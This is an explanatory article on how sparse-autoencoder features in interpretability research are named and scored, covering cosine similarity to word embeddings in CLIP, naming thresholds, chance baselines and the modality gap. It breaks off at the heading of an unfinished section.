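# How unlabelled interpretability features are scored by name similarity and held-out activation

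## What is being scored when a feature has no label?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the quantities the network computes between input and output. Many current methods extract thousands or even millions of *features*, which are scalar quantities inside the network that each seem to track something in the input, such as Arabic script, fog or the Golden Gate Bridge. These methods work without a list of things to look for, so the features have no names. A researcher who wants to know what feature 2,817 tracks, or whether it tracks anything, has to propose a meaning and judge it, usually with no correct answer for comparison. Nobody can do that by hand for a million features, so researchers compute scores instead. How much a score can establish depends on what a feature is and where it comes from.

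### From activations to features

When a network processes an input, each layer outputs a list of numbers, its *activations*. A list of 512 numbers is a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each number belongs to one neuron, and many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction in activation space, with each direction mixing many neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things are present at once.

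A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one non-negative number per feature. For feature $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one fixed vector per feature, each in proportion to the feature's activity:

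$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's *decoder direction*. All the features together, with their directions, make up the SAE's *dictionary*. With the decoder directions held at unit length, training adjusts the weights to reduce, on average over a great many activation vectors,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few features. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. Several newer designs replace the sum with a cap on the number of active features.

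Dictionaries can be far larger than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to about 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the active features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

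This objective does not reward features for being meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no insight into the model. It could assign a separate feature to each input. Real SAEs often yield features that people can understand, but this is an empirical finding that someone has to check feature by feature.

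### Pictures and words in one space

Some models make it easier to match a feature to a word. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both output vectors of the same length, called *embeddings*. Training made the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. A space that two kinds of input share in this way is called a *joint embedding space*. Similar models exist for sound and text.

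The measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For example, in two dimensions, a feature with decoder direction (3, 4) and the word "bridge" with embedding (4, 3) have similarity (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. If "violin" has embedding (4, −3), its similarity to the feature is (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0, because the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions have similarity −1. Length doesn't affect similarity, so doubling the decoder direction to (6, 8) changes none of these values. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular, so a similarity that would be low in two dimensions can be high in practice.

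A feature's decoder direction has as many coordinates as the vectors it helps to rebuild. If those vectors are CLIP image embeddings, the direction lies in a space that also contains word embeddings, so the feature can be named after the closest word. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named their features this way in *Discover-then-Name*. No text encoder places names in the space of a language model's middle layer, so researchers came to rely on the inputs that activate a feature.

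### Why the true concepts are unknown

A language model learns by predicting text and CLIP learns by matching captions to pictures. Neither procedure produces a list of the concepts the model formed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) says that comparing SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning because the "true features" are unknown, so nobody can directly check how well an SAE has learned them. Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality in 2024, and a later version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2026) still lists among the work's significant limitations the lack of rigorous methods for judging whether the features capture the model's computations.

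Datasets with human annotations partly make up for the missing labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare features with attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as whether a bird's belly is striped or solid. They treat the annotations as a scalable substitute for asking people about each feature. These annotations are probably the closest available thing to ground truth, but they cover only what somebody decided to annotate. Rao and colleagues note that few datasets have concept labels, and that the labels may describe different things in an image from the ones the SAE detected. A feature that consistently tracks overexposed photographs would fail when scored against a list of bird attributes, because nothing on the list matches it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) add in their survey, *Interpreting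 Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that such datasets narrow the vocabulary of the descriptions and exclude concepts that are not obvious to a human observer.

There may also be no word for what a feature represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, still has no name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give firmer evidence from chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, and four top grandmasters got better at positions that illustrated them,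 so people can understand concepts they have no words for.

Familiar words can also mislead. In 2017 OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that the label hides. They grant that a long description may substitute for a missing word, but complain that it is cumbersome. The lack of a suitable word is therefore a much bigger problem when scoring one-word names than when scoring sentence-long descriptions.

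### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a feature comes with a name and a score of 0.9. A reader might take the number as support for any of these:

- *Coherence*: the feature responds to one recognisable kind of thing.
- *Name fit*: the proposed name or description is right for that thing.
- *Use*: the model's later computation depends on the feature.
- *Recovery*: the dictionary as a whole matches the structure that the model really has.

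A feature can be coherent and still be given a name that fits it badly. Suppose a feature from an SAE for CLIP image embeddings is active on 50 out of 1,000 new photographs, all of which show a mesh of thin crossing lines: 22 chain-link fences, 12 tennis nets and rackets, 9 window screens and 7 fishing nets. The list of candidate names lacks "mesh", and the closest word on it is "tennis". That name is right for only 12 of the 50 photographs, and the feature stays at zero on another 30 tennis pictures in which no net or racket is visible. A test of how well "tennis" predicts the feature's activity would therefore return a low score, and a researcher might discard a coherent feature that only needed a different name. If the researcher instead tested how alike the 50 photographs are, the score might be high, and "tennis" would go into the published list.

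Rao and colleagues found such features by showing people the images that activated each feature most strongly. They asked whether the images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, how accurate the name was. Some features rated as consistent had inaccurate names, and the researchers suspect that the limited vocabulary was the cause. A name can also look right on every available photograph and still be wrong. If striped bellies mostly appear against one kind of background, a feature for the background will match the annotation "striped belly" rather well. Klotz and colleagues therefore also use pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, and check whether the matched features change as they should.

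Showing that the model uses a feature requires different evidence, because use concerns what happens after the feature becomes active. When Templeton and colleagues argue for an interpretation, they ask separately whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and whether changing the feature's activity changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. With a better name, the mesh feature might pass the first check but fail the second, if no later computation depends on it.

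Good scores for individual features do not show that the dictionary as a whole has recovered the true directions in the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each sample, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. When some directions were far more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

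Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each of a model's representations is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that under suitable conditions larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, beginning with the most common. Nobody has a list of the atoms for a real model, so they tested one consequence of the theory, which is that features in small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their features. These results count against the common view that SAE features are mostly artifacts of dictionary size and training data. They don't show that the shared features are the model's own, since SAEs with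 the same training objective could also repeat the same distortions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, and the question is still open.

### What a stand-in has to do

A *proxy* is a quantity that researchers measure in place of one they cannot. Every score for an unlabelled feature is a proxy, and so is the SAE's training objective. Templeton and colleagues found that objective useful because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but it is not always reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. Researchers who chose an SAE by that trade-off alone would have rejected the Matryoshka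 design.

A proxy for meaning has to meet at least two requirements. It should score a feature higher with a correct name than with an incorrect one, and a coherent feature higher than an incoherent one. It should also fall when someone deliberately makes the feature or the name meaningless, for example by shuffling the names among the features or replacing the learned directions with random ones. If the score stays high after that, it was reflecting something other than meaning.

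Chanin sets out a longer list of requirements for scores that compare whole SAEs. Such a score should track the ground truth where it is known, improve during training, stay the same when only the random seed changes, separate SAEs by more than its own noise, and give the same ranking under settings that ought to be interchangeable. In his audit, two scores in the widely used SAEBench suite failed the second requirement. Both measure how removing selected features affects a classifier, and with 500 features removed, both got worse as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were the best. Repeatability alone doesn't make a score valid, because an arbitrary function of the features can be perfectly repeatable.

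That leaves agreement with the truth, which can be scored only where the truth is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a synthetic model with thousands of known features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. These features are random directions with no meaning in words, so they cannot be used to check the two scores that bear most directly on meaning. One score tests whether a language model can read a feature's description and predict where the feature will be active. The other compares the text embedding of a feature's name, which has nothing to match in the synthetic model.

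Those scores fall into two families. The first, *name similarity*, measures how close the text encoder's embedding of a candidate name is to the feature's decoder direction. It requires a joint embedding space and takes very little compute, since it doesn't process any images or sound clips. It assumes that a decoder direction points towards the words for whatever activates the feature. Rao and colleagues found that names with higher similarity tended to be more accurate, which gives the assumption some support, but the score itself doesn't include any observations of the feature activating.

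*Activation proxies* start from those observations. A researcher runs inputs without concept labels through the network, records where the feature is active, and measures whether those inputs resemble one another or whether a description predicts them. The inputs should be *held-out data*, meaning inputs that were not used to train the features or choose the names. A description written from twenty examples will fit those twenty, partly by accident, so only new examples can test it. These scores can measure coherence as well as name fit, and they work in the middle of a language model, where name similarity has nothing to compare. Feldhus and Kopf call checks of a description against a feature's inputs input-based, and distinguish them from output-based checks, in which the evaluator changes the feature and observes the effect on the model's behavior. Input-based scores don't measure that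 effect, so a feature that determines the model's answer can get the same score as one that no later layer uses.

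## How does a text embedding give a feature its name and score?

Rao and colleagues needed to name features because they were building a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first turns an image into a list of named concepts and then chooses a class from a weighted sum of them, so that a person can see which concepts led to the choice. Other researchers usually picked the concepts first, often by asking a language model which ones suited the task, and then trained a model to detect them. However, the image encoder might not be able to detect every concept on such a list. Rao and colleagues instead used an SAE to find features that CLIP already computes, and named them afterwards. A wrong name doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier uses only the features' numerical values. The error therefore doesn't show up in test results, but it misleads the person who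 reads the explanation.

### The naming rule

The training images came from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web photographs. Rao and colleagues passed them through a version of CLIP's image encoder that outputs 1,024 numbers per image, and trained an SAE with 8,192 features to rebuild these embeddings. The captions played no part. For the vocabulary they took the 20,000 most frequent English words and embedded each one with CLIP's text encoder. Each feature then received the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its decoder direction $d_i$:

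$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\, \cos\big(d_i, T(v)\big), \qquad \text{score}(i) = \max_{v \in V}\, \cos\big(d_i, T(v)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $T(v)$ is the text embedding of the word $v$, and "arg max" means the word with the largest cosine. Both the preprint and the published version print "arg min", which would give every feature the word that fits it worst. This is clearly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes choosing the closest embedding. Naming the whole dictionary takes 8,192 × 20,000 cosines, about 164 million, which can be computed in one matrix multiplication.

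The decoder in this SAE has no offset, so when feature $i$ is the only active feature, the output is a multiple of $d_i$. This output is like CLIP's embedding of a picture that contains only one concept. Since CLIP places pictures near their captions, the word closest to $d_i$ should belong in the caption of such a picture, and so be a sensible name for the feature.

This works only if the SAE has separated the concepts, since a direction that mixes fog with harbours doesn't represent either one alone. A direction learned from images must also lie closest to the right word, even though CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions (the *modality gap*). Rao and colleagues called it surprising that the directions aligned so well with words.

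### From a cosine to a confidence score

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. Feature A is active on photographs of lighthouses, and feature B on photographs with nothing obvious in common. The cosines below are invented.

| Word | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| beacon | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| harbour | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The rule names feature A "lighthouse", with a score of 0.48, and feature B "harbour", with a score of 0.13. Researchers also use the *margin* between the best word and the runner-up, which is 0.48 − 0.41 = 0.07 for feature A (a ratio of 1.17) and 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.02 for feature B (a ratio of 1.18). The ratios are almost the same, although feature A's name is right and feature B's is meaningless. Feature A has a narrow lead because "beacon" is nearly a synonym of "lighthouse", and feature B has one because all three words are equally bad.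 In this example, only the best word's cosine distinguishes the good name from the bad one.

Rao and colleagues used the cosine similarity as a measure of confidence in a name. A similarity of 0.48 doesn't mean a 48% chance that the name is right, but they used the scores to rank features and, in one test, to discard those with weak matches. They illustrate the method with features named "turquoise", "fog", "asleep" and "smiling", whose most activating images fit the names strikingly well across four datasets. They say they selected these from the features with high cosine similarity, so the pictures show the method at its best and aren't a representative sample of the 8,192 names.

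### The user study

To test whether the score matches human judgment, Rao and colleagues sorted the features by the cosine of the assigned name and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For each feature, they showed participants the name and a grid of twelve images, the four that activated the feature most strongly in each of three datasets. Participants rated the consistency of the images and the accuracy of the name, each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Those who saw no shared concept in the images could answer "not applicable" to the question about the name.

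The baseline was nine neurons from CLIP's own image embedding, again three each with high, intermediate and low alignment. Their names came from CLIP-Dissect, an older method that names a neuron from the images that activate it. The researchers circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

The paper plots the ratings but gives no averages, so the plots show only the direction of the results. Participants found the SAE features clearly more consistent than the CLIP neurons and generally rated the SAE features' names as more accurate. In both groups, consistency fell as alignment fell, and the features with the lowest similarity were rated poorly.

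This is encouraging, but fifteen features are weak evidence about the other 8,177. The "high" group covers almost a quarter of the dictionary, so the study doesn't show whether a name at rank 1,900 is as good as one at rank 10. The comparison of name accuracy also varies both the kind of unit and the naming method, and either could explain the better ratings. Participants saw only the strongest activations, so a feature that activates at full strength on lighthouses and half strength on chimneys would have looked consistent to them.

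The cosine compares a direction with a word, but it was also related to consistency, which is whether the images had anything in common, before anyone judged whether the word fit. This would make sense if directions that track nothing recognisable tend to lie far from every word. A low score therefore has at least two possible causes. The feature may be incoherent, or it may be coherent but its word is missing from the list, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which applies.

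Rao and colleagues also ran a small check against the human labels in SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs annotated with 102 attributes. They used those attributes as the vocabulary, dropped features whose best cosine fell below a threshold, and merged features that had received the same name. They then compared each image's predicted attributes with its annotated ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 18.3 out of 100. A baseline that matched images directly to the attribute words with CLIP, without an SAE, scored 22.0, and an earlier concept-based method had reported 15.7 in a similar setting. The named features were therefore slightly worse than CLIP alone at detecting these attributes. Rao and colleagues fairly point out that the SAE was not trained to find them, but the test gives no sign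 that using named features improves detection.

### A nearest word always exists

The rule returns a word for every feature, including meaningless ones. A rough calculation shows how high a meaningless feature can score. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03. If the 20,000 word embeddings pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random decoder direction would typically be about four standard deviations above zero, near 0.13. Real word embeddings cluster together, so the true figure for CLIP will differ, but some positive score is nearly guaranteed. Adding words can never lower the best cosine, so a larger vocabulary raises the scores of meaningless features as well as good ones, and a threshold that worked for 20,000 words may be too lenient for 100,000.

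A vocabulary that is too small harms the names more visibly. Rao and colleagues looked for pairs of features that had the same name but different images. Two features were both called "bridges", for example. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature received the more specific name that suited it. When they instead removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively. Two features named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" when those names were available, and "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was removed.

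Because the substitutes are not random, they can mislead. Someone who found a feature called "lisbon" in a published list might conclude that CLIP has a unit for that city, and some of the high-scoring photographs might even show Lisbon. Rao and colleagues picked these few pairs to illustrate the problem and give no count of how many features in the dictionary have it. The problem also appears elsewhere in the paper. When they trained a classifier to separate land birds from water birds and kept the five most heavily weighted features for each, the list for land birds was "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic".

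They suggest that a larger vocabulary, or one tailored to the training images, would improve the names. It probably would, but it wouldn't help with features that have no meaning or whose meaning takes a sentence to express.

### Thresholds and margins

The obvious remedy is to leave a feature unnamed when no word fits. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, took over the naming rule, this time with the correct "arg max", and objected that it assigns a word however poor the match. They worked mainly with Matryoshka SAEs. These learn to rebuild each embedding several times over, with few active features and then with more, which encourages a hierarchy from broad concepts to fine ones. The vocabulary came from frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images. A name counted as valid only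 if it met three conditions:

- its cosine similarity to the decoder direction was above 0.42;
- that similarity was more than twice the similarity of the second-best word;
- it was the single best match for its feature, so that each feature kept one name.

Few names survived. The table gives the number that met all three conditions, for dictionaries of two sizes.

| SAE design | Valid names, 6,144 features | Valid names, 24,576 features |
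|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak sparsity penalty | 8 | 0 |
| ReLU, strong sparsity penalty | 97 | 16 |
| TopK, 64 active features per image | 238 | 238 |
| Matryoshka, weighted towards few active features | 140 | 121 |

The Matryoshka SAE that the researchers used for their later experiments had 140 validly named features out of 6,144, or 2.3%. (The appendix gives the starting number as 37,445 "neurons", which cannot be right for a dictionary of this size and is probably the number of words in the vocabulary.) A version with four times as many features had only 121 valid names, or about 0.5%.

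The other 98% are not necessarily meaningless. The vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "bird" and "birdie", or "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A feature for the colour blue could match all three almost equally well and so fail the margin test. The lighthouse feature above would fail for the same reason, with a ratio of 1.17 where the test requires 2. Synonyms can't be the whole explanation, though. In the smaller Matryoshka dictionary, 237 features had a best match with a cosine above 0.42, and the margin test then removed 97 of them, so most features had already failed on similarity alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the SAEs may have learned few clean concepts or spread each one over several features, but they say that the composition of the vocabulary rules out a firm conclusion. They also checked the top words of each accepted feature by hand, so the filters served to produce a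 shortlist, which seems the right use for them.

The 0.42 cut-off is also specific to one setup. Their SAE, unlike that of Rao and colleagues, subtracts a learned offset from each embedding before encoding it, so they had to decide whether to subtract the same offset from the word embeddings. This subtraction changes the origin from which angles are measured. The highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2 with the subtraction, while correct matches scored above 0.42 without it. Over 95% of the words had the same best feature either way, but a cut-off of 0.42 would have accepted many names without the subtraction and practically none with it. Anyone using the cut-off with a different model, vocabulary or preprocessing step would have to recalibrate it.

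A threshold can instead be set from the distribution of similarities. In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) wanted to adjust music searches by concept, for example to find the same kind of track without guitar. This meant using the naming rule in reverse, to find the feature for a given word. For each of about 300 music tags, they computed the similarity to all 4,096 decoder directions of an SAE trained on audio embeddings, fitted a bell curve to the results, and kept the features whose similarity was more than four standard deviations above the mean. If the similarities followed the bell curve exactly, a feature would pass by chance for roughly one tag in eight.

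In fact several features often passed for a single tag, and there was rarely one clear winner. This undermines the margin as a test of quality. If a model spreads "violin" over four features, a narrow lead for the best one is what a correct match should look like. (Zaigrajew and colleagues compare words for one feature, while Guinot and colleagues compare features for one word, but both approaches start from the expectation of a single best match.)

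### Starting from the words instead

All these difficulties arise because the SAE learns its directions first and somebody has to find words for them later. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the naming step by using directions that come from words in the first place. Their dictionary consists of the CLIP text embeddings of 10,000 common single words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from LAION captions, after removal of near-duplicates. For an image embedding $z$ they look for a small set of non-negative weights $w$ that rebuilds it from these word embeddings:

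$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j,$$

where each column of $C$ is the embedding of one dictionary entry. The formula closely resembles the training objective of an SAE. The difference is that $C$ stays fixed, so there is nothing to train, and the computer only solves for the weights of each image. Before doing so, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average concept embedding from the words, to compensate for the modality gap. A typical image ends up with between 5 and 20 concepts.

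The method assumes that CLIP embeddings add up, so that the embedding of a picture of a dog on a beach lies near the sum of the embeddings of "dog" and "beach". Bhalla and colleagues found that this holds approximately when they placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and embedded the result. For ImageNet pictures, the combined embedding was close to an equal mixture of the two separate embeddings, with weights of 0.48 and 0.45, although the mixture's cosine similarity to the real embedding was only 0.76.

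In SpLiCE, the direction for "bridge" is the embedding of the word "bridge", so a name can't be attached to the wrong direction. Words missing from the dictionary can still make its descriptions worse. It described curly-coated retrievers, a dog breed missing from the dictionary, well, as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". But many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't easily describe, and adding the class names to the dictionary improved classification considerably. If a concept like mesh were missing, SpLiCE would describe it as a blend of fences and nets, and users wouldn't learn that the model has a single direction for it. An SAE could find that direction but give it the wrong name, such as "tennis".

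The evidence on how much of an embedding the words capture is mixed. Classification was nearly as accurate from embeddings rebuilt with the word dictionary as from the originals, and more accurate than with a dictionary of 15,000 random directions. By cosine similarity, however, the word dictionary often rebuilt the embeddings no more accurately than the random one, so a good reconstruction is not evidence for the names. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to non-semantic "noise" in CLIP's embeddings, such as lighting or camera position, which words aren't meant to capture. They may be right, but the same result would appear if part of what the words miss were meaningful and had no short name. Testing a dictionary made only of words can't show which explanation is correct.

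### What is still in use

Researchers were still using SpLiCE in 2026, often on data other than photographs. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to embeddings of geographical locations, and *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses it to compare text embeddings before and after a model has learned a better prompt. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) adapts it to video as a baseline for a new method. SpLiCE needed about 42 and 38 concepts per embedding on two of the video datasets. Bhalla and colleagues cited research in which people understood explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts, so these lists may be too long to read comfortably.

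Naming a feature by its closest word also remains common, usually with additions. *CFM* (2026), a concept model for vision, still assigns the label with the highest cosine similarity, but it uses a larger vocabulary merged from several sources and puts each entry into sentence templates before embedding it. It also departs from the original rule by not relying on the decoder direction alone. In its hierarchical Matryoshka SAE, the decoder direction of a fine-grained feature contains only what the broader parent features don't capture, so a feature for Dalmatians might have a direction closer to "spotted" than to any dog.

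Other researchers name features without using the decoder direction. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training so that words and images activate the same features, then names each feature after whichever of 98,619 words activate it most. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that Discover-then-Name works only when the model under study is CLIP. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it for a description. They regard the resulting name as "only a hypothesis" and have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept before they build a classifier on it.

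According to *AnyBottle* (2026), a single pass of CLIP similarity takes little compute but tends to miss a concept's exact boundaries. The paper's own method keeps only the few dozen concepts that a task needs, few enough to test each name on generated or edited images and then have a person check it. Guinot and colleagues call direct text alignment a common method in joint embedding models and use Discover-then-Name as their baseline. They report that the features closest to a tag often aren't the ones active on music with that tag.

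## When does the closest name point to the wrong feature?

A name's score is the largest of many cosines, so it is partly due to chance. The estimate of 0.13 for a meaningless feature comes from treating all the directions as random, and a real model's baseline can be quite different.

### What luck alone produces

The estimate comes from the cosine between two independent random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the angle between them, so we can let the first direction lie along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 1,024 coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/1,024. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1/1,024) = 1/32, or about 0.031. In this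 many dimensions, its distribution is almost exactly a bell curve.

On a bell curve, one value in 20,000 lies above 3.9 standard deviations, so about one of 20,000 random words should score that high. The highest score averages slightly more, about 4.0 standard deviations. Dividing by 32 gives a cosine similarity of 0.126, or an angle of 83 degrees, so even the closest word is nearly perpendicular to the feature. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) studies how the smallest angles among random points behave and gives a rigorous basis for the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal.

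A rough formula for the largest of $N$ chance cosines in $d$ dimensions is $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$. It runs a little high, giving 0.14 instead of 0.126 for 20,000 words in 1,024 dimensions, but it shows that vocabulary size matters much less than dimension. Increasing the vocabulary to 100,000 words raises the chance score only to about 0.137, while halving the dimension to 512 raises it to about 0.18. The highest chance score also rises with the number of features being named, and would be about 0.18 across a dictionary of 8,192 random features.

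By this standard, the cut-off of 0.42 that Zaigrajew and colleagues used is far above what chance would produce. But the calculation assumes that directions spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions, and the embeddings of real models don't.

### Why real embeddings need their own baseline

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, computed the cosines between all pairs of embeddings from several encoders and found averages well above zero, which means the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. This was true even of networks with random weights, so a high average cosine isn't evidence that the inputs have related meanings.

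An invented example shows how a direction shared by all words changes the chance score. Suppose every word embedding is 0.8 times a shared direction $m$ plus 0.6 times a random direction of its own. Any two words then have a cosine of about 0.64. If a meaningless feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $m$, the shared direction contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to its cosine with every word. The random part of the closest word adds about 0.07, for a score of 0.31. An equally meaningless feature at right angles to $m$ would score only 0.08. A researcher who used 0.13 as the baseline would accept the first feature and reject the second.

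The baseline therefore has to come from the model itself. One way to get it is to generate artificial directions with the same average and spread as the real decoder directions, then name them using the same procedure and vocabulary. The distribution of their best cosines shows what a meaningless feature would score in that space. Guinot and colleagues did something similar in reverse. For each music tag, they fitted a bell curve to its similarities with the features, taking the curve's centre and width from the data. The curve fitted most features well, but at the upper end a small group lay closer to the tag than it predicted, and those are the features that may actually be related to the tag.

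### The modality gap

The cone for text is also in a different place from the cone for images. This is the modality gap, and researchers usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(t_i) \right\rVert,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders and $x_i$ and $t_i$ are a picture and its caption. The distance varies from model to model. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), it mostly shrank as either encoder grew, with a small rise for the largest ones.

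The two regions can be close together without overlapping. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) also trained a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Accuracy of 50% means the two kinds are mixed together, and 100% means they are completely separate. They started a CLIP model with no gap by either measure and trained it under ideal conditions. The distance between the averages increased only slightly, yet the classifier could now separate images from text perfectly. They conclude that CLIP's training objective creates the gap, but Liang and colleagues had traced it to the two encoders' random starting weights, which produce two different cones that training then preserves. The cause matters for training a model without a gap, but for naming features in a finished model, it matters more which comparisons the gap disturbs.

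### Choosing a name and choosing a feature

Let $m$ be the average text embedding. For a decoder direction $d_i$ and a word embedding $t_v$, both of length 1, the cosine splits into two parts:

$$d_i \cdot t_v = d_i \cdot m + d_i \cdot (t_v - m).$$

The first part depends on the feature but not on the name, so it adds the same amount to every name's score for a given feature and can't change which name ranks first. It does vary between features, so it can decide which feature ranks first for a given name.

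In this invented example, someone wants the feature for "piano". Feature A is active on pictures of pianos, and feature B is active on posters covered in writing.

| Feature | From the text average | From "piano" itself | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pianos) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B (posters) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Feature B scores higher, although A is a far better match for what is specific to "piano". B is closer to text in general, which would raise its score by the same amount for "violin" or "fog".

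Naming goes from feature to word, so the offset mostly doesn't affect which name is chosen, but it does affect the confidence score. If the best name for B is "poster", with 0.20 from the word itself, its score is 0.50, while A gets 0.30 for a name that fits better. Ranking features by the cosine of their names, or discarding those below a threshold, compares features with one another, so the offset affects the result. A list of the "most confidently named" features could be partly a list of the features closest to the text region.

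The choice of name isn't completely safe either, because a decoder direction can contain part of the *image* average as well as the text average. The formula's offset is the text average, which is the same for all words, but some words lie closer to the image average than others. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured a closely related effect in image classification, where the model picks the best class name for a photograph. They subtracted from each photograph's embedding its average component along the main direction that separates images from text. This changed 27% of the predictions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, with 7.8% of the photographs going from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. These percentages don't carry over to feature naming, because a feature direction isn't a photograph, but the result shows that a word's position relative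 to the gap can decide which name comes first.

Their other experiments clearly show this dependence on the comparison. When images and captions competed in a single search index, and only items of the other kind counted as correct, the unmodified models almost never put a correct item in the top ten. Their ranking score was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the main direction that separates images from captions raised it to 0.216. Removing the same direction made results worse in ordinary search, where captions are compared only with images and images only with captions.

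### Subtracting the average

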